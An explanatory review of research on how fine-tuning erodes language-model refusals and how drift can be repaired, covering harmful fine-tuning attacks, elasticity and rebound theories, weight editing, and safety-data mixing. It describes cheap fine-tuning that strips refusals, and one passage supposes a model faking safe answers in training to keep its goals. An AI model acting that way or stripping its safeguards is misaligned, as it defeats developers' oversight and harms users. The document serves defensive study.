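# Whether restoring AI safety behavior after drift is as cheap as eroding it

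## How the costs of eroding and restoring safety behavior are compared

Companies that release large language models usually train them first to behave safely, which includes refusing requests such as help with building a weapon. Safety behavior means these refusals and anything else developers train into a model for safety. It depends on the same weights (the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes) as the model's other abilities, so later training for another purpose can disturb it. Researchers have known since 2023 that a small amount of such training can badly erode refusals, sometimes even when the data contain nothing harmful. Whether anyone can restore the behavior as cheaply is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how cost and restoration are defined.

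Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can change a model in minutes, but people take much longer to review the changes. If small updates keep coming, a model's behavior, and perhaps its values, could change faster than anyone checks. Systems that update themselves make this worse. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks on its own) collect lessons from its past work over three rounds. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4% without any change to its weights. They also followed models that train on tasks they generate themselves, and found that safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Developers have less control over this self-generated data, so they have fewer chances to add safety examples. Quick repair would reduce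 the problem, because developers could detect drift somewhat late and still restore the old behavior soon afterward, but they would still have to detect it.

### How a model learns to refuse

A newly built language model can only continue text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's weights until it gives those answers a high probability. Formally, they look for the change in weights that minimizes the sum of −log p(answer | prompt) over all examples. For safety training, the prompts include harmful requests and the answers are refusals. With enough examples, the model also refuses harmful requests that were not in the training data.

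People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect one, so a second stage works from comparisons. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate model that predicts which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can leave out the separate model. Their method, DPO, takes a prompt with a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l and minimizes

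−log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here π is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The constant β controls how closely the model must stay to that copy, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it has the largest effect on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. If the prompt is a harmful request, the preferred answer can be a refusal.

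Either method can train all of a model's weights or only a small set of added ones. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the original weights and trained an added set, called an adapter. The adapter replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W₀. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, this cut the storage for each fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports experiments in which adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and most datasets used to erode or restore refusals are small.

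These procedures are not specific to safety. Fine-tuning can build, erode or restore refusals depending on the training data, so it makes sense to compare the resources needed to erode them with those needed to restore them.

### The first well-known measurement of erosion

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine-tuning erodes safety behavior. They wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Their harmfulness rate is the share of responses graded 5. They measured it before and after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, first on explicitly harmful examples and then on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

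| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. On Llama-2, the ten-example run took five gradient steps, or updates to the model's weights.

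Qi and colleagues found it an "unsettling asymmetry" that a hundred examples or fewer had undone safety training that used thousands or millions. This compares the effort of breaking refusals with the effort of building them in the first place, but a developer repairing a model doesn't start from nothing. They also took the result as a sign that safety training makes only fairly shallow changes to a model. If that is right, the changes might also be quick to restore, but the 2023 figures don't show whether they are.

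These figures are also old and come from older models. OpenAI, Google and other providers have since begun to screen the data that customers upload, according to the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Screening doesn't prevent erosion through harmless data, though, and developers who download open models can skip it. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples still quickly weakened the refusals of a later Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even good data can do some damage. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions and afterwards found some bad behavior on unrelated questions, though less than when they used the most downvoted answers. One possible cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training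 overwrites what a model learned earlier.

### Four remedies and what they cost

A developer can reduce the loss of safety behavior during fine-tuning by mixing safety examples into the training data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes this as common practice. Larger fine-tuning datasets need more safety examples. Mixing is a preventive measure, so its success doesn't show that lost refusals are easy to restore.

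Repair by training means fine-tuning a model on safety examples after it has lost refusals. Huang and colleagues give two reasons why providers who fine-tune models for customers usually don't do this after each job: repeating all of safety training for every customer takes too much computing, and the repair may damage the customization the customer wanted. The first reason is much weaker if a small number of examples is enough, as in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), where 10 safety examples reversed the effect of 100 harmless ones and 50 reversed the effect of 5,000.

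Editing a model's weights directly can also repair it, without any training. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model, average its internal activity over each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space associated with refusing. They write this direction into the weights of the fine-tuned model, but only into the part that is most active on harmful prompts, so it should have little effect on ordinary requests. A version of Google's Gemma-2-9b-it that others had fine-tuned for finance fulfilled 71.8% of harmful finance requests before the edit and 7.0% after. Its score fell from 68.0% to 66.7% on a finance test and from 91% to 86% on a reading comprehension test.

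The remaining option is to go back to a saved copy. With an adapter this is trivial, since subtracting BA from the weights leaves W₀. Restoring a saved copy is the only remedy that brings back the earlier model itself, but it discards everything the model has learned since, wanted or not. It also requires knowing which copy is still good, which may not be obvious after a slow decline like the one Shao and colleagues recorded over 200 steps. Their coding agent's weights never changed, so the equivalent there would be to delete its memory.

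Which of these methods is easy depends on whether researchers count safety examples, training steps, computing time, the usefulness the model loses, or human work. The weight edit takes no training steps, but Chhabra and colleagues had to tune its strength and extent separately for each model. Going back to a saved copy takes almost no computing but can discard months of improvements. Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they first checked by hand that every example was harmful. Even example counts are hard to compare, because a DPO example contains two answers and a supervised example contains one, and training may pass over the same ten examples once or five times.

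For the worry about speed, the cost that matters most is time, and a simple sum is useful here:

time exposed = time to notice + time to diagnose + time to repair + time to check

Exposure time is how long people use a model whose safety behavior has eroded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer needs fourteen days to notice a problem, three to find its cause, one hour to retrain the model and two days to test the result. Users are then exposed for nineteen days and one hour, and an instant repair method would shorten that by only the hour. Experiments on repair mostly measure just the retraining step. Erosion can happen without anyone noticing or diagnosing anything, so repair could require the same number of training examples as erosion and still take much longer.

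### What a refusal score leaves out

Most of the experiments report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. A lower rate means a safer model.

A model that refuses every request, or answers every request with gibberish, has a harmfulness rate of 0%. Qi and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when longer fine-tuning on Alpaca did not increase harmfulness further. They thought the model had probably become worse at answering requests in general, including harmful ones. Developers recognized early that a harmless response is not necessarily useful. The human raters for *Llama 2* (2023) used a five-point scale, on which a response that had no safety violation but was unhelpful scored only 3.

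Pushing a model toward refusal is the easy part of repair, but it can also cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Chhabra and colleagues gave 1,000 harmless instructions to models before and after applying several methods of strengthening refusals. Their own method raised the share of wrongly refused instructions by 0.2 percentage points on average, while five rival methods raised it by between 7.5 and 94 points, though the researchers may not have got the best results from the rival methods. A model that refuses nearly every harmless instruction will do very well on a test made up only of harmful ones, so an attack success rate after repair means little without the over-refusal rate and preferably a score on ordinary tasks as well.

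The rate also depends heavily on what is asked and how. A Llama-2 model in the same study, fine-tuned on medical text, fulfilled none of 100 standard harmful requests, which alone would have suggested that nothing needed repair. But it fulfilled 28.8% of harmful medical requests, and an automated attack that searches for wording to defeat refusals succeeded 31% of the time. Researchers also grade answers differently. Some search for stock refusal phrases, some use a classifier, and some ask GPT-4. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions from attack success rates rest on comparing unlike things or on measurements of doubtful validity. It is easy to make that mistake by comparing the erosion figure from one paper with the repair figure from another. The attack success rate also can't be found by subtracting the refusal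 rate from 100%. In the coding agent of Shao and colleagues, refusals fell by 45 points while attack success rose by only 20, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so about a quarter of the final responses were neither refusals nor successes.

If a repaired model passes good tests without refusing harmless requests, its safety behavior has returned, but the model may not be back in its earlier state. The weight edit is a clear case where it isn't. In the medical Llama-2 model, Chhabra and colleagues traced the weakened refusal signal to the early layers. Their edit restores the signal at a later layer and leaves the early ones as fine-tuning left them. This need not matter to someone who only wants the model to refuse today, but it means that passing the tests is little evidence that the model's values are what they were. Behavior can also change more than the model's internal state does. In *When Safety Routing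 Breaks*, merely starting the eroded model's answer with "I'm sorry" cut attack success substantially without any change to the weights, which suggests that much of what the model needs in order to refuse was still there.

A test run right after a repair doesn't show whether the repair will last. Developers keep fine-tuning models after repairing them, and the bad behavior may return during that later training, which is called relapse. A repaired model may also respond to the same training differently from a model that never drifted. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Testing for either effect requires giving both models the same further training and comparing the results.

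## What theories of fine-tuning predict about the two directions

Two theories of fine-tuning differ on whether safety behavior is easier to erode or to restore. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a fine-tuned model tends to slip back toward what it learned in pretraining, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text. If so, safety behavior should be easy to lose and comparatively hard to restore. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive an equation in which a behavior, good or bad, is easy to reverse when it rests on a narrow set of answers. Both groups use "alignment" for any behavior that fine-tuning adds, which in some of their tests means refusing harmful requests and in others means writing positive film reviews.

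### The pull of the pretraining data

Ji and colleagues start from a pretrained model θ₀ and train it on an alignment dataset Dₐ, which gives an aligned model θ₁. Inverse alignment uses a dataset much smaller than Dₐ to turn θ₁ into a model that behaves almost like θ₀, meaning that its distance from θ₀, on some chosen measure, is below a small number ε. A model is elastic if a simple procedure can do this. Like the "asymmetry" of Qi and colleagues, this definition does not cover the effort needed to restore alignment, so an elastic model could still be easy to restore.

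Their explanation of elasticity relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text probability p, an ideal code based on the model needs about −log₂ p bits to store it, so a text with probability 1/8 takes three bits. Training a model to predict a dataset is therefore equivalent to finding a short code for it, and training on several datasets is like finding one short code for all of them.

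The theorem has three datasets: D₁ for pretraining, D₂ for alignment, and D₃ for a little further fine-tuning. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is very large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is very small. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, then

dγ₂/dl = Θ( k · dγ₁/dl )

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As new data come in, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. With 10,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment text, the ratio would be about 10,000. The shared code is an average over the datasets weighted by size, and pretraining supplies nearly all of the weight. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so the soft one stretches much further, and the small alignment dataset is the soft spring.

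The theorem supports this picture less strongly than it appears to. Its proof assumes that probabilities in all three datasets follow a Pareto distribution (a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones) with the same parameters, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. The proof also treats the model as if it had trained on all the data at once, although in practice the order matters a lot. The signs are also inconsistent, because Ji and colleagues read a rise in γ as worse compression but define γ as a constant minus the compressed length per symbol, which rises when compression improves. It is safer to read the theorem as a statement about how much each fit changes than as a proof that alignment must be what suffers.

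### Experiments on elasticity

Ji and colleagues also tested whether models resist alignment in experiments that don't depend on the proof. They fine-tuned three pretrained models and saved each at three points, θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. They then trained each saved version on answers from the others. Training θ₁ on the answers of θ₃ continues the original fine-tuning (forward alignment), and training θ₃ on the answers of θ₁ goes back toward the pretrained model (inverse alignment). A lower training loss means the model fits the new answers more easily.

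| Fine-tuning data | Llama2-7B, inverse / forward loss | Llama2-13B, inverse / forward loss | Llama3-8B, inverse / forward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 0.1666 / 0.2346 | 0.1835 / 0.2345 | 0.2341 / 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.2011 / 0.2542 | 0.1825 / 0.2429 | 0.2393 / 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.2845 / 0.2883 | 0.2464 / 0.2606 | 0.2277 / 0.2709 |

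Going back had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, including those between neighboring versions. But the gaps on safety data were small, at less than 3% between neighboring versions of the two Llama-2 models. The two directions also have different target texts, so a lower loss could just mean that the less-trained model writes more predictable answers.

Ji and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on what they call rebound. They trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started with better scores but fell faster and ended up worse. In every case, scores fell steeply at first and then much more slowly, which would make sense if the models dropped quickly to their pretrained behavior and then stayed near it. The first drop was faster in larger models (Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion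 parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. If this trend continues, safety behavior should become easier to erode as models grow, though a check on a 72-billion-parameter model showed only that the effect still exists at that size.

Ji and colleagues also reversed the order, training models on negative film reviews first and positive ones afterwards, and the rebound appeared again. So elasticity isn't specific to bad behavior, and it should also help remove a bad habit that the pretrained model didn't have.

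Later evidence on whether models move toward their pretrained state is mixed. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples, choosing either those with the largest gradients, which call for the biggest changes in the weights, or those with gradients near the median. They then used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to compare each fine-tuned model with its pretrained and safety-trained versions.

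After fine-tuning on the large-gradient examples, Qwen-2.5-7B was at a distance of 0.14 from the pretrained model and 0.25 from the safety-trained one, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 after fine-tuning on the median examples. Its attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the large-gradient examples, but only to 5.8% with the median ones. Llama-3.1-8B shifted in the same direction but stayed much closer to its safety-trained version (0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51). Bach and colleagues found modest signs in the last layer that the large gradients pointed back toward the pretrained weights, but none in the middle layers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also conflicts with part of this, reporting about equal damage from random, large-gradient and small-gradient selections of harmless data.

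### Splitting a training step into two forces

Huang and colleagues leave the pretraining corpus out of their equation and ask what a single training step does to a model in its present state. They define an alignment score S as the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer to a randomly chosen prompt:

S = average over prompts x of Σ π(y | x), summed over the acceptable answers y

In experiments another model judges which answers are acceptable. For harmful prompts, S is the share of answers that it judges safe.

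The derivation is easiest to follow when the whole answer is one token, a word or piece of a word. The model gives each possible token i a raw score zᵢ, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities πᵢ. Let p be the distribution of answers in the training data. For supervised fine-tuning, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is π − p, so a small step of size η changes them by

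Δz = η K (p − π)

K is the kernel, a matrix that measures how much changing one token's score also changes the scores of other tokens through their shared weights.

The next step is to find out what this does to S. Let a be the model's distribution over acceptable answers only, rescaled to sum to one, and let b be the same for unacceptable answers. To first order, softmax gives

ΔS = S(1 − S) · (a − b)·Δz

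Only score changes that separate acceptable from unacceptable answers affect S. The model's full distribution is the mixture π = S·a + (1 − S)·b. Putting this and Δz into the equation gives

ΔS = η S(1 − S) · [ (a − b)·Kp − (a − b)·K(S·a + (1 − S)·b) ]

The term with p is the driving force, which depends on how much more the training data resemble the model's acceptable answers than its unacceptable ones. The remaining term, including its minus sign, is the rebound force, which depends only on the model's own distribution and the kernel.

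"Force" is a slightly misleading name, because the model changes only when it is trained. If the training data match the model's current behavior (p = π), the two terms cancel exactly. The rebound matters when new data don't support the current behavior, as with ordinary instruction data that contain no refusals.

Real answers have many tokens, so the full theorem sums the same expression over every position, weighting each by the probability that the model reaches it through a particular sequence of tokens. A particular sequence becomes less probable as it gets longer, so the first few tokens have the most influence. This fits the earlier finding that starting an eroded model's answer with "I'm sorry" restored many refusals.

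### A worked example

The equation becomes simple if K is the identity matrix, so that a push on one token's score moves no other score. Then

rebound = −S · Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) · Σbᵢ²

The sums of squares measure concentration. A model with only one way to refuse has Σaᵢ² = 1, and a model with ten equally likely refusals has Σaᵢ² = 0.1. The values below are invented for illustration.

| State of the model | S | Concentration of refusals | Concentration of harmful answers | Rebound |
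|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, with nearly identical refusals | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.755 |
| Safe, with more varied refusals | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.28 |
| Harmful, with nearly identical harmful answers | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.755 |

In the first row, −0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = −0.755, and the negative sign means a push toward less safety. More varied refusals cut that push by almost two-thirds. The harmful model in the last row mirrors the first row, and its rebound toward safety is just as strong.

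But the change in S also depends on the factor S(1 − S), which is 0.0475 in all three rows and 0.25 at S = 0.5. A very safe or very harmful model therefore changes slowly at first, even with a large rebound, and then speeds up. With the concentrations in the first row, the rebound's contribution to ΔS is about 0.036η in size at S = 0.95 and 0.088η at S = 0.5. Huang and colleagues describe extreme states as more reversible. The rebound force is stronger in those states, but S may not change faster in the first few steps.

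The same arithmetic shows how a model could keep a trace of its earlier safety training that no refusal test detects. If a developer repairs the harmful model in the last row with refusals distributed like the few it still produces, the driving force is 0.1 and the total is 0.855. If those few refusals had stayed nearly identical after the original safety training, with a concentration of 0.8, the total would be 1.52. S is 0.05 in both cases, but repair would begin almost twice as fast in the second. Huang and colleagues report this re-exposure speed-up in experiments with three stages of training and call it rehearsal priming.

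They couldn't measure the forces directly in large models because the distributions and the kernel are too big, so they tested whether models change as the equation implies. To vary concentration, they paired the harmful prompts of Qi and colleagues with four sets of safe answers. One set repeated a single refusal, one drew on ten stock refusals, one had ordinary answers written by another model, and one had those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty or poetic. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each set and then on either harmful answers or Alpaca. Starting from the same safety level, models trained on the narrower sets lost safety faster, even on Alpaca, where the driving force should be small. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, which covered DPO as well as supervised training, also reports that fixed refusals are fragile under continued fine-tuning.

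In another test, models were trained on bad advice until they showed emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behavior learned from narrow bad examples. A few training steps on good advice removed most of the misalignment. Models trained to be safe also lost their safe behavior quickly when trained on unsafe answers.

### Where the two accounts disagree

These quick reversals don't settle which theory is better, because elasticity also predicts them. Huang and colleagues began with pretrained models that had received only light instruction training, so both the safe and the misaligned models were returning to roughly where they had started. The two theories differ more clearly on which kinds of drift should be easy to repair. Neither paper sets this out, so the table below is an inference from their arguments.

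| Drift | If elasticity dominates | If the two forces dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals fade during harmless fine-tuning | Repair is hard, because it moves the model away from pretrained behavior | Repair is easy if the remaining refusals still resemble the repair data |
| Narrow harmful training makes a model worse than it was after pretraining | Repair is easy up to the pretrained level and harder beyond it | Repair is easy, because the rebound is strong |
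| Varied harmful training makes a model worse than it was after pretraining | Repair is easy up to the pretrained level and harder beyond it | Repair is slower, because the rebound is weak |

With both concentrations set to 0.1 and S = 0.05, the rebound is 0.09 after varied harmful training, compared with 0.755 after training on nearly identical harmful answers. On this account, a model with one crude bad habit is much easier to restore than one that has learned to be harmful in many different ways. A developer who relied on elasticity would worry more about the gradual loss of refusals, since the pretrained model never had them. The developer could also try to change the pull toward pretrained behavior by putting more safe behavior into the pretraining data.

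The repairs in *When Safety Routing Breaks* needed few examples even though they moved models away from the pretrained state, which fits poorly with a strong version of elasticity. But they don't refute elasticity, because it predicts only relative rates and not how many examples a repair needs.

A more direct comparison uses models whose safety score has fallen back to its starting value. If they had returned to their earlier state, they should give the old safety answers the same probability as before. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of those answers was −1.38 in the starting model. After the longest safety training and its reversal it was −1.04, so the model still assigned them a considerably higher probability. The difference generally grew with the amount of earlier safety training. Huang and colleagues regard this as compatible with elasticity but not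 explained by it. Some of the difference may come from the reversal itself, which used the same prompts with unsafe answers. Still, it is evidence that a model's safety score can return to its starting value while its probabilities still reflect the earlier training.

### What the assumptions leave out

Huang and colleagues assume a relatively stable kernel, meaning the pattern of influence between examples stays about the same during fine-tuning. Some evidence supports this. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites tests by Ren and Sutherland in which the relative influence of one example on others was roughly stable. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel of a fine-tuned language model changes in size but keeps much the same direction. But *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large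 Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning doesn't always follow the linear approximation that a fixed kernel implies. Huang and colleagues limit their claims to supervised fine-tuning on small datasets and say it is unclear whether they hold at industrial scale. Their runs used 8,192 examples per stage and models of 2 to 8 billion parameters.

If the kernel does change, the equation may miss an important cause of erosion. Springer, Lee and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) that harmless training often starts in directions that don't affect safety and then curves into the few that do. Under their assumptions, movement into those few directions grows at least as fast as t², where t is training time. The damage grows with the square of the movement, and so with t⁴. Early in training, doubling the time would multiply the damage by sixteen, which could make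 a smooth process look like a sudden collapse. Their main experiments tested whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions and whether overlap with them predicts harm, but did not test the t⁴ growth. Overlap predicted harm fairly well for full fine-tuning but poorly for LoRA adapters.

Springer and colleagues don't discuss repair, but they treat training that points straight into the sensitive directions as a separate case, in which movement grows in proportion to t from the beginning. Training on safety examples presumably falls into this case. If so, a short repair could make faster early progress than erosion from harmless training did, which is a third possible answer to how much training repair takes compared with erosion.

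Reinforcement learning is a larger gap in the theory. In supervised fine-tuning the target p stays fixed, but in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, so the training data change as the model changes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends a similar step-by-step analysis to DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO, but Huang and colleagues leave both methods for future work. Ji and colleagues found rebound with DPO in their film-review tests.

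*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by using each to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier ability. With both methods, the amount of forgetting followed the KL divergence between the new and original models on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own current answers. These experiments mostly measured general skills, not refusals, but they suggest that reinforcement learning may erode safety more slowly than supervised fine-tuning. It may also be a poor way to repair a badly eroded model, since a model that almost never refuses produces almost no refusals to reward.

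Both theories also leave out deliberate resistance. When Ji and colleagues write that models "resist alignment", they mean a statistical pull toward earlier data. A model might instead recognize that it is in training and give safe answers so that developers won't change its goals. S is an average over a chosen set of prompts, so it could reach 1 even if the model's behavior elsewhere stayed the same. Neither theory estimates how much effort it would take to correct that behavior.

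## Experiments that mix safety examples into training

When a developer mixes safety examples into a fine-tuning dataset, each update trains the model both to do the new task and to refuse harmful requests. If the balance is right, the model keeps refusing throughout fine-tuning and doesn't have to relearn this behavior afterward.

A simplified case shows why a small share of safety examples might be enough. Suppose that refusing takes a single token, which the model chooses with probability q. In supervised fine-tuning, a safety example raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − q. It has almost no effect while the model still refuses, and more effect as refusals weaken. If safety examples make up a share s of the data, and the rest of the data lowers the score by a constant amount u per step, the two pushes balance when

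s(1 − q) = u, so q = 1 − u/s

With the invented values s = 0.05 and u = 0.005, the model settles at refusing 90% of the time. Doubling the share of safety examples to 10% raises this to 95%. On this simple account, mixing always leaves some loss of refusals, and each doubling of the share of safety examples halves that loss. The protection lasts only while training includes safety examples, so the next round of fine-tuning needs them too.

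### The first trials

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. They took questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies from a chatbot, turned them into instructions, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe answers, which they reviewed by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, roughly 2% to 5% of the mix, made Meta's LLaMA-7B much less harmful and hardly changed its scores on three standard benchmarks.

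LLaMA-7B had no earlier safety training, however, so Bianchi and colleagues were teaching it to refuse rather than preserving refusals it had already learned. Their result may be more relevant to restoring safety behavior than to preventing its loss. If a few hundred examples can teach refusal to a model that never had it, a model that has lost it probably doesn't need many more.

With 2,000 safety examples, the model also refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds. A later paper, *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), suggests a partial remedy. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on difficult harmful prompts refused 32% to 36% of plain harmless ones. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts worded like attacks cut this to between 14% and 17%, but attack success on one benchmark rose by three to five percentage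 points.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already had safety training, on data that included safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues. The table gives harmfulness rates, with the number of safety examples in parentheses.

| Fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | No safety examples | Small addition | Medium addition | Large addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
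| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |

Mixing helped every time, but even one safety example for each harmful one left the harmfulness rate almost 13 times as high as at the start. With Alpaca, four times as many safety examples made no real difference, which the simple balance above doesn't predict. Qi and colleagues point out that the original model had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that supervised safety examples may not reach the same level. They also found that harmful behavior could survive mixing and appear only when the prompt contained a certain cue.

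The choice of safety examples may matter more than their number. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added random samples from three public safety datasets when fine-tuning models for specific tasks. The results were inconsistent, and for some combinations of model, task and dataset, the model ended up less safe than without the samples. The researchers then chose examples that targeted the model's own weaknesses. For each harmful prompt, they compared the model's internal activity for its own answer with its activity for the dataset's safe answer, and kept the examples with the largest gap. With 1% added safety data, the average attack success rate against Llama3-8B-Instruct over seven tasks was 59.23% for random examples and 13.70% for chosen ones. This fits the simple balance, in which an example that the model already refuses has little effect.

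### Preventing emergent misalignment

Refusals aren't the only behavior that fine-tuning can damage. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly bad answers about programming, law, medicine or security. They then asked it 24 general questions and had another model judge the answers. They compared five kinds of defense:

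- A KL penalty adds a cost when the model's predictions on the training data depart from those of the original model.
- LDIFS adds a similar cost for changes in the model's internal activity.
- Persona-vector steering adds a direction associated with "evil" behavior to the model's internal activity during training. The weights then have less reason to move in that direction themselves, and the developer removes the addition afterwards.
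- Inoculation prompting has the same purpose, but uses a system prompt that tells the model to be malicious during training.
- Interleaving is a form of mixing, with ordinary helpful answers equal to 5% of the training data.

For interleaving, Kaczér and colleagues tried both random answers and selected ones. To select them, they first trained several models to be misaligned and scored each candidate answer by

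(L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

L is the average loss per token on the answer, and ε is a small constant that keeps answers with a very low L_aligned from dominating. A high score means misaligned models assign the answer a much lower probability than the aligned model does. Many top-scoring answers were refusals. The researchers filtered these out because they made the fine-tuned model's replies to general questions less coherent. The selected examples that protected the model therefore showed good behavior in general and included hardly any refusals.

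The misalignment rates below are averages over the four datasets. The algebra task changes the meaning of the arithmetic symbols, so the model has to learn rules that contradict the usual ones. The last column comes from a smaller model, which solved 66.3% of the mathematics problems before reinforcement learning.

| Defense | Misaligned general answers | Algebra with changed symbols | Mathematics after reinforcement learning |
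|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 30.0% | 90.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 29.4% | not tested |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 28.5% | 91.3% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0% | 36.1% | not tested |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.8% | 34.9% | 38.3% |

Each score comes from a single run, so small differences in the first two columns mean little. The KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment but also kept the model from learning the new algebra at all. It did no harm on a Faroese question-answering task, so the harm seems to depend on how far the new task departs from what the model already does. Steering worked best against misalignment in supervised training, but in reinforcement learning it left the model worse at mathematics than before training.

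The model still learned the new algebra with selected interleaving. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test this method in reinforcement learning, where random interleaving did no harm. Selected interleaving added only about 5% to the training compute, plus the compute for scoring the candidates once. In Qwen2.5-32B the same 5% was less effective, but it still reduced the average misalignment rate from 30.3% to 4.5%.

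Interleaving limited how far the bad behavior spread but did not remove it. After training on the bad medical answers with selected interleaving, the 7B model gave misaligned answers to 1.5% of general questions but to 52.4% of medical ones, and the medical rate was about the same as without any defense. Kaczér and colleagues count keeping narrow behavior as a strength, because a provider's customers may want a model to learn something narrow and unusual.

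### Leaving out the most damaging examples

A developer who has no suitable safety examples can instead remove some of the task data. Bach and colleagues based a defense on their finding that examples with large gradients did the most damage to safety. In each batch, they first discard examples whose loss is unusually high or low. They then compute the gradients of the remaining examples and train only on the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median.

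They tested this on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The attack success rates below are averages over the four stages.

| Model | Standard training | Random selection | Gradient-based selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

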